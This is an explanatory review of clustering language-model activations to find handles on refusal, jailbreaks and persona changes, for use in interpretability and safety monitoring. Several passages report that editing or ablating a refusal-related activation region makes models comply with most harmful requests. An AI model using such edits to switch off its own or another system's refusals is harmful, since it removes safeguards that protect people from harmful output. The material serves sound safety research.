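# Unsupervised activation clusters as handles on refusal, jailbreaks and persona changes in language models

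## What does it mean to find a behaviour in a model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A surrounding program picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. To get from the passage to the probabilities, the model computes many intermediate results, called activations. These are long lists of numbers that researchers can record and overwrite while the model runs. Interpretability researchers study activations to work out how a model arrives at its output, and much of the interest in this work comes from safety. If a pattern of activations appears whenever a model is about to refuse a request, or to answer one it should have refused, a developer could watch for the pattern or change it.

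One way to look for such patterns is to sort activations into clusters of similar activations, without specifying what the clusters should mean, and then check whether any cluster coincides with a behaviour. Researchers have only recently tried this on refusal and related behaviours, mostly in small models with public weights.

### Activations as points in space

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it:

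h(layer n) = h(layer n−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward update works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

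An activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer, and researchers usually take it from the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A 100-token prompt therefore yields 3,200 activations in Gaperon, each a point in 4,096-dimensional space. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token of the prompt has access to the whole request. This makes it the natural place to read the model's state just before it replies.

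Grouping points requires a measure of closeness. A common one is the angle between two vectors, which the cosine expresses as a single number:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number, and neither measure depends on the vectors' lengths. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, indicates a strong resemblance.

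A component that all activations share can hide the differences between them. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) clusters activations after a subtraction of this kind, called centring. The paper presents centred cosine distance as a reasonable starting point and not necessarily the best choice. Cosine distance ignores length, so it misses anything a model encodes in the length of an activation.

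### Why similar contexts lie close together

The output step gives one reason to expect activations to form groups. The probabilities depend only on the final rescaled vector, so two contexts with nearly the same final activation get nearly the same prediction. Roughly speaking, a model that has to predict the same continuation for two different passages must also give them similar final activations. This effect is weaker in earlier layers, where activations also carry information used at later tokens. Even so, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that the first layer already rotates activations sharply, from a representation of the current token towards one that aligns with the prediction of the next.

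Elman (1990) gave the classic demonstration, using a network that is tiny by current standards. The training text consisted of 10,000 computer-generated sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", drawn from a vocabulary of 29 words and joined without breaks. Each word was coded as 31 bits with only one switched on, so the codes for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash". The network had 150 hidden units, whose values correspond to an activation, and its only task was to predict the next word. After six passes through the text, Elman froze the network, recorded the hidden values at every word, averaged them for each of the 29 words, and clustered the averages into a tree by similarity.

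Elman's tree had nouns on one branch and verbs on the other. The verbs divided further according to whether they take a direct object always, sometimes or never. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. The network formed these categories without being given them, because they help predict what comes next. The grouping depended on more than the identity of the word. When Elman replaced "man" throughout with "zog", a word that was not in the training data, and did not train the network further, "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held.

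Elman notes a weakness of the demonstration in a footnote. Words of the same category follow similar words, so their averages would resemble one another even in an untrained network. Elman then clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual occurrences, and none fell in the branch of a different word. This result supports the word clusters more than the categories, because an untrained network would probably also group the occurrences of each word, since they share an input code. Running the same clustering on the network before training would be a stronger control.

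Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already clustered the hidden values of a simple recurrent network trained on strings from an artificial grammar. The clusters reflected a string's whole path through the grammar so far, to the extent that the path mattered for predicting the next symbol. Clusters like these are closer to what we need when searching for behaviours, because whether a model refuses depends on the entire request and hardly at all on its last word.

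### Behaviours in the output, handles inside the model

Developers turn a base model, which predicts text, into an assistant by training it further on instructions and suitable replies. This training, called instruction tuning, usually teaches the model to decline some requests, and a reply that does so is a refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. A persona is the character a model speaks as, including its traits and manner. The default persona is a helpful assistant, but a prompt or further training can change it.

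An observer can recognise these behaviours from the text. Harmfulness is a property of the request, but it is easily confused with refusal because a well-trained assistant mostly refuses harmful requests. One occurs without the other when a model refuses a harmless request, or when a jailbreak gets it to comply with a harmful one. A cluster of harmful requests is therefore not necessarily a cluster of refusals.

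If nearby activations tend to lead to similar continuations, refusals should be easier to find than jailbreaks or personas. Refusals tend to open in a few similar ways whatever the topic, so the activations just before them are likely to lie close together. A successful jailbreak leads to an answer that may open like any other helpful answer, so there is less reason to expect a separate group. A persona influences hundreds of tokens without determining any one of them, which may also make it harder to find. These expectations are based on geometry, and each needs to be tested separately.

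A handle is something inside the model that tracks or drives a behaviour. If it tracks refusal, for example, its value should differ between prompts the model goes on to refuse and prompts it goes on to answer. Researchers often score this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A high AUROC does not guarantee that changing the handle will change the behaviour, just as a speedometer needle tracks a car's speed but bending it does not slow the car.

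*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places the available methods on a range from correlation to cause. Testing outputs establishes what a model does under the test conditions. Reading activations locates information that correlates with the behaviour. Only an intervention, which alters the activation and observes the result, gives evidence that the model uses that information. The survey adds that even a confirmed mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, because an edit that works in one setting may fail in another.

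The layer where clusters best separate harmful from harmless prompts can be a poor choice for controlling whether a model refuses. In a revised version of the paper, Rumbelow edited activations so that the component typical of harmful prompts took on the value typical of harmless ones, then counted how often the model complied with harmful requests. In Gemma-2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, clusters separated the prompts best at layer 18, but the edited model complied in 22% of cases there and 88% at layer 14. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a somewhat larger model from Meta, complied in 16% of cases at its best-separated layer, layer 17, and 91% at layer 14. The test covered only four layers per model and 32 prompts per layer, so the rates are imprecise, but the gaps are too large to come from a few borderline replies.

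### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The most familiar way to get a handle on a behaviour starts from labelled examples. A researcher collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, records an activation for each, and trains a small classifier, or probe, to tell them apart. A typical probe computes w · a + c, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation a plus a constant c, and turns the result into a probability. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation extends along it. A simpler method, which needs no training, is to average the activations of each class and subtract one average from the other. Researchers can measure activations along the resulting direction, or intervene by adding it to an activation or removing it. Much of the early work on probes addressed linguistic questions, such as whether a layer's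 activations reveal a word's part of speech. The standing objection to probes also dates from that period, and is that a probe can show that information is present even if the model doesn't use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ offset + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

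The d's are learned directions, or features, and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, and the designer fixes the number of features in advance. The SAE that Rumbelow uses for comparison has about 16,000 features for activations of 2,304 numbers, and it was trained on 4 billion activations. People or other models name the features afterwards by inspecting the texts on which they are active. Since several features can be active together, an SAE can describe a single activation as French, polite and a refusal, whereas plain clustering assigns it to one group. SAEs have dominated unlabelled discovery for some years, but Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be illusory or play no causal role.

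### The case for leaving labels out, and the reply

A labelled set covers only what its makers thought of. Suppose a team builds a probe for harmful requests from examples of weapons, fraud and malware. The probe may do very well on held-out examples of the same kinds and miss another kind entirely, and the team won't see this in the test scores because the test set has the same gap. Rumbelow argues that probes in general find only the concepts someone knew to look for. Barez and colleagues discuss methods that require a list of concepts in advance, and suggest that methods that discover structure may be more useful when the worry is an unknown failure. They also note that a model may rely on concepts that people have no ready name for, and no labelled set could contain those.

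One argument against clustering is that labelled methods take little effort and often work better. A difference of averages only requires computing two means and subtracting one from the other, and examples of refusal are easy to find. The two approaches can be compared on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can distinguish passages that express a named concept from contrasting passages, for 500 concepts. Rumbelow tested clusters on it at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it.

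| Method | How it uses labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | to fit the detector | 0.946 |
| Difference of averages | to fit the detector | 0.946 |
| Word counts, no activations | to fit the detector | 0.931 |
| SAE, best feature per concept | to choose a feature | 0.911 |
| Clusters, first version of the paper | to choose a cluster | 0.881 |
| SAE, one pre-assigned feature | to pair feature and concept | 0.755 |

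The revised version of the paper raises the cluster score to 0.937, which closes most of the gap to the probe. Two labelled methods that fitted a direction to positive examples only scored lower than the clusters, at 0.809 and 0.712. A classifier that uses only word counts, not the model's activations, scores 0.931. Much of what AxBench measures can therefore be detected from the text alone, so a high score is little evidence that a method can detect behaviours such as deception, which the wording may not reveal.

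The table also shows that only the forming of clusters is done without labels. Someone still has to use labels to decide which cluster stands for which concept. The choice of text also brings in assumptions. For a first experiment on refusal, Rumbelow built the clusters from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, a mixture that already contains the contrast being studied. General web text avoids this, but it may contain few points at which an assistant would refuse. Clustering can reveal an unforeseen group only if the text used to form the clusters includes examples of it. When a behaviour is easy to name and examples are easy to collect, a labelled direction is therefore the standard that clusters have to beat. The argument for clusters is stronger for kinds of jailbreak or persona change that nobody has listed.

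The idea of using clusters as ready-made handles on these behaviours comes from a post that Jessica Rumbelow published in May 2026 to introduce the method. As future work, the post proposed building a dictionary (the full set of clusters for one model and layer) from a deployed model, finding the regions that become active during refusals, jailbreaks, persona switches or deception, and then monitoring or ablating those regions while the model runs. Ablation means removing a component from the activations to see whether the behaviour depends on it. In an experiment on Gemma-2-2B-it, removing the direction of a single region could reduce refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to almost none. The post reported no experiments on jailbreaks or persona switches, and no tests of monitoring on a deployed model.

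## How are activations grouped without labels?

The simplest common method is k-means, which sorts points into a number of clusters, k, that the user fixes in advance. It starts from k provisional centres, for example k activations picked at random, and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every activation to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean (the centroid) of its activations.

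The procedure ends when the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between activations and their centres, but different starts can lead to different final clusters. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), which compares k-means with other clustering methods on activations from four language models, therefore runs k-means from three random starts.

k-means works best on clusters of a particular kind. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which groups occurrences of words by meaning, notes that the method assumes roughly spherical clusters of similar size. Behaviours may not fit that description. Refusals, for instance, are likely to be a small share of an assistant's ordinary replies. Splitting one large group of everyday activations can reduce the total distance more than giving a small group of refusals its own centre.

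Agglomerative clustering avoids this assumption. It starts with each activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest, until the clusters are too far apart or the desired number remains. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) applied it to BERT, an early transformer, and used 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. The standard procedure scales poorly because it compares every activation with every other. One million activations form about 500 billion pairs, and storing one distance for each would take roughly two terabytes.

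A recursive form of k-means gives a similar tree of clusters with much less computation. For layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, ordinary k-means first forms 64 clusters. K-means with k = 2 then splits every cluster in two, five times over, which gives 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters. A flat run with 2,048 clusters compares each activation with all 2,048 centres on every pass. The recursive form compares it with 64 centres at the first stage and two at each of the five later stages, or 74 in total. The activations for this dictionary, nearly 25 million of them, come from 50,000 documents in the Pile, a public collection of training text. A random sample of one million, centred and scaled to length 1, is enough to place the centres. Each of the 25 million is then assigned to the nearest of the 2,048 final centres.

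Some branches of the resulting tree make sense at every level. One cluster of nouns splits into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. A cluster of verbs divides less sensibly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. This is a risk with any binary tree, because k = 2 forces a split whether or not the cluster has two natural parts. A group split near the top also stays divided at every level below.

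### Leader clustering with fixed exemplars

k-means has to go through its data repeatedly, and someone has to choose k. Leader clustering goes through the data once and adds a region whenever an activation is too far from the existing ones. Rumbelow uses it to build the dictionaries of Exemplar Partitioning. The motivation, according to *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning*, is that much of the work of finding interpretable structure does not require the training objectives of an SAE.

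Before clustering starts, a calibration sample fixes two quantities. One is the centre, μ. The method averages the directions of the sampled activations, scales the result to length 1, and multiplies it by the activations' average extent along that direction. The other is the threshold, θ, which it takes from the cosine distances between pairs of activations in the sample. The user chooses a percentile p, and θ is the distance that p percent of pairs fall below, averaged over batches. The activations then pass through the following steps:

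1. Centre the activation and scale it to length 1: φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖.
2. Find the nearest exemplar, meaning the activation that founded a region.
3. If the distance is at most θ, add the activation to that region.
4. Otherwise, make the activation the exemplar of a new region.
5. Stop when a full batch produces no new regions.

In practice, the program processes thousands of activations at once. If some match no existing exemplar, it groups them with each other before creating new regions.

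Setting the threshold as a percentile adapts it to each layer, since typical distances may differ between layers, but the number of regions can still vary. With p = 1, Rumbelow obtained 20,295 regions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 5,796 at layer 20 of its instruction-tuned version. With p = 10, Rumbelow obtained 203 regions at layer 12, so the average region held about 0.5% of the activations.

The stopping rule depends on the batch, which for the dictionaries built on the Pile is 128 passages of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations. Rumbelow did not tune this number and notes that later text may still produce new regions. A kind of activation that occurs once in 100,000 tokens will be absent from about 85% of batches, so construction can end before the method has processed enough examples of a rare behaviour, or any at all.

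The fixed exemplar is the main difference from k-means. Other one-pass methods usually represent a cluster by a running mean, and Rumbelow gives two reasons against this. The mean of several activations may not resemble anything the model computes, which makes it hard to interpret. A running mean also moves as the cluster grows, which changes which activations join next. In Rumbelow's trials, the moving clusters often drifted towards the mean of all the data and absorbed most of the activations. An exemplar does not move, and it comes with the prompt that produced it. The method still records each region's mean for later use, and in a test of concept detection the means did better than the exemplars at every resolution.

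### A worked example

Five vectors of length 1 in a plane can show how this works, since an angle fully describes each one. Suppose the threshold is 30 degrees, a cosine distance of 1 − cos 30° ≈ 0.13, and the vectors arrive at 0, 20, 50, 60 and 35 degrees, in that order.

| Vector | Nearest exemplar so far | Angle between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | none | – | founds region A |
| 20° | 0° | 20° | joins A |
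| 50° | 0° | 50° | founds region B |
| 60° | 50° | 10° | joins B |
| 35° | 50° | 15° | joins B |

The regions are {0, 20} and {50, 60, 35}. If 35 arrives first instead, followed by 0, 20, 50 and 60, it starts a region. The vector at 0 is 35 degrees away, so it starts another. The vector at 20 is 15 degrees from the exemplar at 35 and 20 degrees from the one at 0, so it joins 35, as do 50 and 60. The regions are now {35, 20, 50, 60} and {0}. The vectors and the threshold are the same, but 20 and 60 now share a region and 0 is alone. The same happens with real activations, and some regions change much less than others when the data is reshuffled.

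The method also stores each region's coherence, the length of the average of its members' unit vectors. Both regions from the first order have a coherence of about 0.98. From the second order, the region of four has a coherence of 0.97, and the region with only the vector at 0 has exactly 1. Any region with one member has a coherence of 1, so that value means little without the number of members.

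The example also shows how a running mean drifts. Suppose the vectors arrive in ascending order, at 0, 20, 35, 50 and 60 degrees. With a fixed exemplar at 0, the vector at 35 is too far away and starts a new region. With a running mean, the vector at 20 has already moved the first region's mean to 10 degrees, so the vector at 35 is only 25 degrees away and joins that region.

Once the dictionary is complete, the threshold no longer applies. Each new activation goes to the region of its nearest exemplar, however far away that is, so every activation belongs to exactly one region. In the first version of the example, a vector at 200 degrees would go to region B, even though it is 150 degrees from region B's exemplar. The region's number alone doesn't include this distance, so the method can also return several of the nearest regions or the distances to all of them.

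An activation within the threshold may still be about equally far from several exemplars. In a comment on the method, Tyagi suggests keeping the threshold for joining a region and setting a higher one for founding it. Activations between the two thresholds would not affect the dictionary but could be assigned to a region later. The founding threshold must be at least twice the joining threshold, in degrees, to guarantee that no activation is within the joining threshold of two exemplars. With a founding threshold of 60 degrees, both orders of the example leave a single region, with its exemplar at 0 degrees in the first order and 35 in the second. The first order would also skip three of the five vectors during construction. The change therefore makes regions more distinct but coverage coarser, and the result still depends on order.

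### Mixtures of factor analyzers

k-means and leader clustering describe a region by a single point. A mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s, also describes how activations vary within each region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models, for the first time as far as they know. The model treats each activation x in region k as a sum of three parts:

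x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centroid. The columns of Wₖ are a few directions along which members of the region tend to differ, and z gives an activation's position along each. The noise term covers the remaining variation, separately for each coordinate. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one region covers film and television genres, and its directions distinguish fantasy, television series and crime stories. Another is centred on the word "National", with directions for historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. Only the subspace spanned by the columns has a fixed meaning, because rotating the columns within it gives an equivalent model.

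Assignment is by probability. Each region has a weight πₖ, its share of all activations, and a bell-shaped density N with mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ holds the variances of the noise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that x belongs to region k:

P(k | x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

A mixture model can assign a point to a region whose centre is not the nearest. Suppose region A is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Region B is round and centred at (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The point (3, 0) is closer to the centre of B, so k-means would assign it there. But it is only one standard deviation from the centre of A and four from that of B. If both regions have equal weight, the mixture model assigns the point to A with 99.7% probability.

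Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such mixtures, using three sizes (about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions) at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each region had ten directions. They ran k-means on 4 million activations to get starting centroids, then used gradient descent on 100 million activations from the Pile to adjust all the parameters and make the observed activations as probable as possible.

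The extra directions capture real structure. When Shafran and colleagues rebuilt held-out activations from their clusters, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of a mixture with the same number of regions. They also write that SAEs had lower error than the mixtures in every comparison, but their figures show this in only 8 of 12.

One concept can also span several regions. Shafran and colleagues asked a language model to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. In 61% of cases at least one neighbour shared the region's theme, and in 20% all three did. A search for a single refusal cluster could therefore miss part of the behaviour even when the clustering is good.

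#### Localisation

Shafran and colleagues next tested whether a mixture can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. In RAVEL, a set of factual questions, this information might be the country a city belongs to. They replaced the relevant part of the activation with the same part from a prompt about another city, then checked whether the model's answer changed to match that city. In the multiple-choice task, the information is the position of the correct answer.

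The table gives accuracy in percent. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions of greatest overall variance. DBM and DAS are supervised baselines that learn from labelled examples. DBM learns which coordinates to replace, while DAS learns the directions.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
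| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE on every line and DBM on five of eight, but DAS beats the mixture on six. The mixture's scores also depend on labels, because a mask trained on labelled examples selects which of its components to replace. Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own prompts instead of using the large general ones, and reported the best setting.

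The RAVEL results provide little evidence about whether clusters are useful, because a single factor analyzer, which doesn't divide activations into regions, scored as well as the mixture. The division only mattered on multiple choice, where the single analyzer reached about 35% in both models. The mixture also trails DBM in both models and PCA in Llama on that task. Using only the centroids was enough for RAVEL, but it reduced multiple-choice accuracy in Gemma from 80% to 39%. A method that keeps only the centroid of each region could therefore lose information that tasks like multiple choice require.

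#### Steering

Shafran and colleagues also used centroids for steering, which means altering activations to push the output towards a concept. They moved the last activation of the prompt part of the way to a centroid:

new x = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

At α = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at α = 1 the centroid replaces it completely. The evaluation covered 250 random centroids or SAE features in each setting, and for each one the model continued the words "I think that" at 15 strengths. A language model then rated how well the continuations expressed the concept and how fluent they were, and only the score at the best strength counted. On Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for SAE features. On Llama it was about a third higher, though the result was weaker at layer 8. Centroids also scored higher than differences of averages in most settings. Naming the concept in the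 prompt worked better than any of the unlabelled methods, as did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Centroids and SAE features were described using different procedures, so a vague description could lower a feature's score even if the feature worked. The interventions also differed, because the SAE method adds a direction to the activation and keeps the rest. The experiment shows that centroids can influence what a model writes about, but it did not test refusal, jailbreaks or personas.

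### Grouping by neighbours

All the methods so far measure distance to some central point. A graph-based method instead links each item to its nearest neighbours, for example the closest 15, and then looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. Two items at opposite ends of a long or curved group can end up together if a chain of neighbours connects them.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, compared this approach with k-means as part of FeatureFinder, a program that searches for SAE features related to a topic. They took 500 prompts in each of 20 languages and described each prompt by its SAE features at layer 0 of a Gemma-2 model. They measured how well the clusters matched the languages with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The silhouette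 score in the last column measures how compact and well separated the clusters are, without using the language labels.

| Method | Agreement with languages | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Agglomerative | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| k-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Random groups | 0.000 | −0.042 |

Among the three real methods, the more compact the clusters were by silhouette score, the worse they matched the languages. Someone who chose a method by compactness would have picked the worst match here, and without labels there may be no reliable way to notice such a mistake.

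The advantage of the graph may not be robust. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried 18 settings of the graph method on a smaller set, with 200 prompts in each of 17 languages. The method produced 185 to 396 clusters for the 17 languages, and agreement was between 0.016 and 0.031. They attribute the low agreement to the smaller amount of data, but they did not run k-means on this set, so it is unclear whether the graph would still have been ahead. The test also concerns SAE features of whole prompts, and language is usually easy to recognise from the words alone, so it is an open question whether neighbour graphs would find refusals in raw activations better than k-means. FeatureFinder needs prompts with group labels to select features, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

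### What goes into the clusters

The choice of activations may matter more than the choice of clustering method. For example, the number of regions depends on the kind of text. Rumbelow ran leader clustering separately on layer-20 activations of Gemma-2-2B from chat, mathematics and code, using the same threshold. Chat produced 89 regions, mathematics 54 and code 42.

Clusters can also be built from prompts chosen for a behaviour instead of from general text. For the later experiments on refusal, Rumbelow used 1,176 harmful prompts from five safety benchmarks and the same number of ordinary instructions. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, these prompts formed 162 regions of about 15 prompts each. Such a dictionary shows the contrast between harmful and ordinary prompts in detail, but not how the regions relate to the rest of the model's activity.

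Token position has a similar effect. If the clustering uses every token, most activations reflect the current word and its immediate surroundings. In the Qwen dictionary, several clusters consist of the word "in": one after verbs, one in medical text and one at the start of sentences. A request of 100 tokens contributes only one activation from just before the reply, and the other 99 can easily obscure it. Using only the request's last token avoids this but discards anything that develops during the reply, which could matter for personas. As a compromise, Rumbelow, working with models trained to hide a secret word, sampled the two fixed tokens that open each assistant turn. Because these tokens are always the same, differences between their activations must come from the context.

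The layer and the model also affect what the clusters represent. Shafran and colleagues found that as the number of regions grew, Gemma's increasingly centred on particular words, whereas most of Llama's still covered broad topics at 32,000 regions. The same method could therefore group requests about weapons in one model and sentences ending in a question mark in another.

Resolution determines which differences are large enough to separate activations. Rumbelow illustrated this with 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each containing a number and two of three colours. At a coarse threshold, the last activations of these prompts formed three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer threshold, they formed six, one for each ordered pair of colours. At a still finer threshold, they formed 29 regions that matched neither the final colours nor the pairs well. No threshold gave a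 region for "blue in brackets" regardless of the final colour.

Clustering separates activations by their strongest component first, then divides the resulting groups by weaker ones. If a persona changes an activation less than the topic does, a coarse dictionary will group activations by topic and mix the personas together. A finer dictionary may have a separate region for each combination of persona and topic, but no single region for the persona. An SAE can in principle have one feature for the persona across all topics.

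Distance is the remaining choice, and part of it is less important than it may appear. For two vectors u and v of length 1, squared Euclidean distance and cosine distance differ only by a factor of two:

‖u − v‖² = 2 × (1 − cos(u, v))

Both measures rank neighbours in the same way once activations are scaled to length 1. The scaling itself affects the grouping, and the mixtures of Shafran and colleagues do not use it.

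### What construction costs

Clustering needs much less data than training an SAE, although the amount depends on the resolution.

| Method | Model and layer | Regions or features | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive k-means | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 20 | 2,048 | 1 million |
| Leader clustering, p = 10 | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 203 | 0.34 million |
| Leader clustering, p = 1 | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 20,295 | 15.1 million |
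| Leader clustering, p = 1 | Gemma-2-2B-it, 20 | 5,796 | 3.6 million |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two layers each | 1,000 to 32,000 | 100 million |
| SAE | Gemma-2-2B | about 16,000 | 4 billion |

Rumbelow's headline saving of about 1,000 times is for the dictionary with 5,796 regions. The saving is about 265 times for the dictionary with 20,295 regions, which is closer in size to the SAE.

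Rumbelow cautions that these counts do not measure computation directly, because leader clustering also has to compare each activation with the exemplars. These comparisons probably add little computation. By a rough estimate, comparing one activation with 5,796 exemplars takes about 13 million multiplications, while running Gemma-2-2B on one token as far as layer 20 takes well over a billion. Leader clustering also needs no gradient descent, so a researcher can build a new dictionary for each layer, model or set of prompts. The larger mixtures take more work to build. A mixture for Gemma-2-2B with 32,000 regions, each described by a centroid and ten directions, has about 800 million numbers, nearly a third as many as the model itself.

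A dictionary of activation regions takes less compute to build than an SAE, but the two overlap little. Rumbelow compared them at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by checking whether a region's direction and an SAE feature respond most strongly to the same tokens. About one in five regions had a close counterpart among the SAE features when the dictionary had 203 regions, and about one in ten did when it had 20,295. In the larger dictionary, fewer than 7% of the SAE features had a close counterpart among the regions. The two methods may divide the same material differently, so low overlap does not prove that either one misses concepts.

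## How is a cluster matched to a behaviour?

Clustering produces a list of numbered regions, each with a centroid, an exemplar and members. It doesn't identify those members as refusals, French sentences or closing brackets, so each region still needs a label. The label may come from a person reading a few prompts, from a list of words or from a program that marks each reply. With hundreds of clusters to choose from, careless labelling can make a meaningless cluster look like a discovery.

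### Ways to name a cluster

The most direct way is to read the prompts whose activations fall in the region. People tend to look for one common theme, but the members don't always share one. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow found a region that groups "began", "started" and "begun" with "ArgsConstructor", a name from program code. Neighbouring regions can help interpret a region. The region for "first" lies next to regions for "second" and "best", which suggests that it represents rank. The region for digits lies next to regions for names in program code, so it may have more to do with position in code than with numbers.

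A quicker way is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if no further layers followed:

token scores = output matrix × rescaled centroid

The tokens that score highest under the logit lens serve as a description of the cluster. For one region in Gemma they are "years", "yrs" and "year", which need little interpretation. The method works best when a cluster corresponds to a particular word. Activations just before a refusal might favour "I", but so might activations before many helpful answers, and a persona may not favour any single token.

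A more informative test for a behaviour such as refusal is to let the model answer every prompt, mark each reply, and compare each cluster's refusal rate with the rate in the whole set (the base rate). In the first refusal experiment, Rumbelow marked replies with a program that searches for typical refusal phrases, and counted a region as refusal-related if its refusal rate was above 30%. Half of the 600 prompts were harmful and the model refused nearly all of them, so the base rate was about 50% and a region could qualify with a below-average refusal rate. The low threshold probably had little effect on the main results, which used only the top region. In a related test, the program also mislabelled garbled output as refusals because it contained apologetic phrases.

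When a behaviour results from further training, a researcher can also compare the model before and after that training. Rumbelow built dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version from the same text, then paired their regions one to one to make the exemplars as similar as possible overall. The median cosine between paired exemplars was 0.24 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 20, and only 15 of 145 pairs at layer 12 and 5 of 176 at layer 20 reached 0.7. Rebuilding a dictionary for the same model with the text in a different order gave cosines of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so order alone doesn't explain the difference. But if instruction tuning changes nearly every region, knowing that a region is new doesn't help much in finding the ones related to refusal. The comparison is more useful when the extra training taught the model one specific thing.

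### How many refusals are enough?

Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts in a set, and clustering produces 160 clusters. One of them has 30 members, and 27 are refusals. If the cluster had nothing to do with refusal, each member would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 27 or more refusals would be

(4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.000004

where the four numbers count the ways to get exactly 27, 28, 29 and 30 refusals. That is about 4 in a million. It would be the right figure if someone had chosen this cluster in advance, but a researcher who picks the most striking of 160 clusters has given chance 160 opportunities. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of clusters, which gives about 0.0007. The result is still convincing.

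Small clusters are much easier to misread. If the model refuses half of the prompts, a cluster of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only refusals, so among 160 such clusters, about ten would look pure by chance. About ten more would contain no refusals. At this base rate, a pure cluster needs at least 12 members before its probability, corrected for testing 160 clusters, falls below 0.05. If the model refused only 2% of prompts, four refusals out of four would have a probability of about 1 in 6 million, so even this small cluster would be strong evidence.

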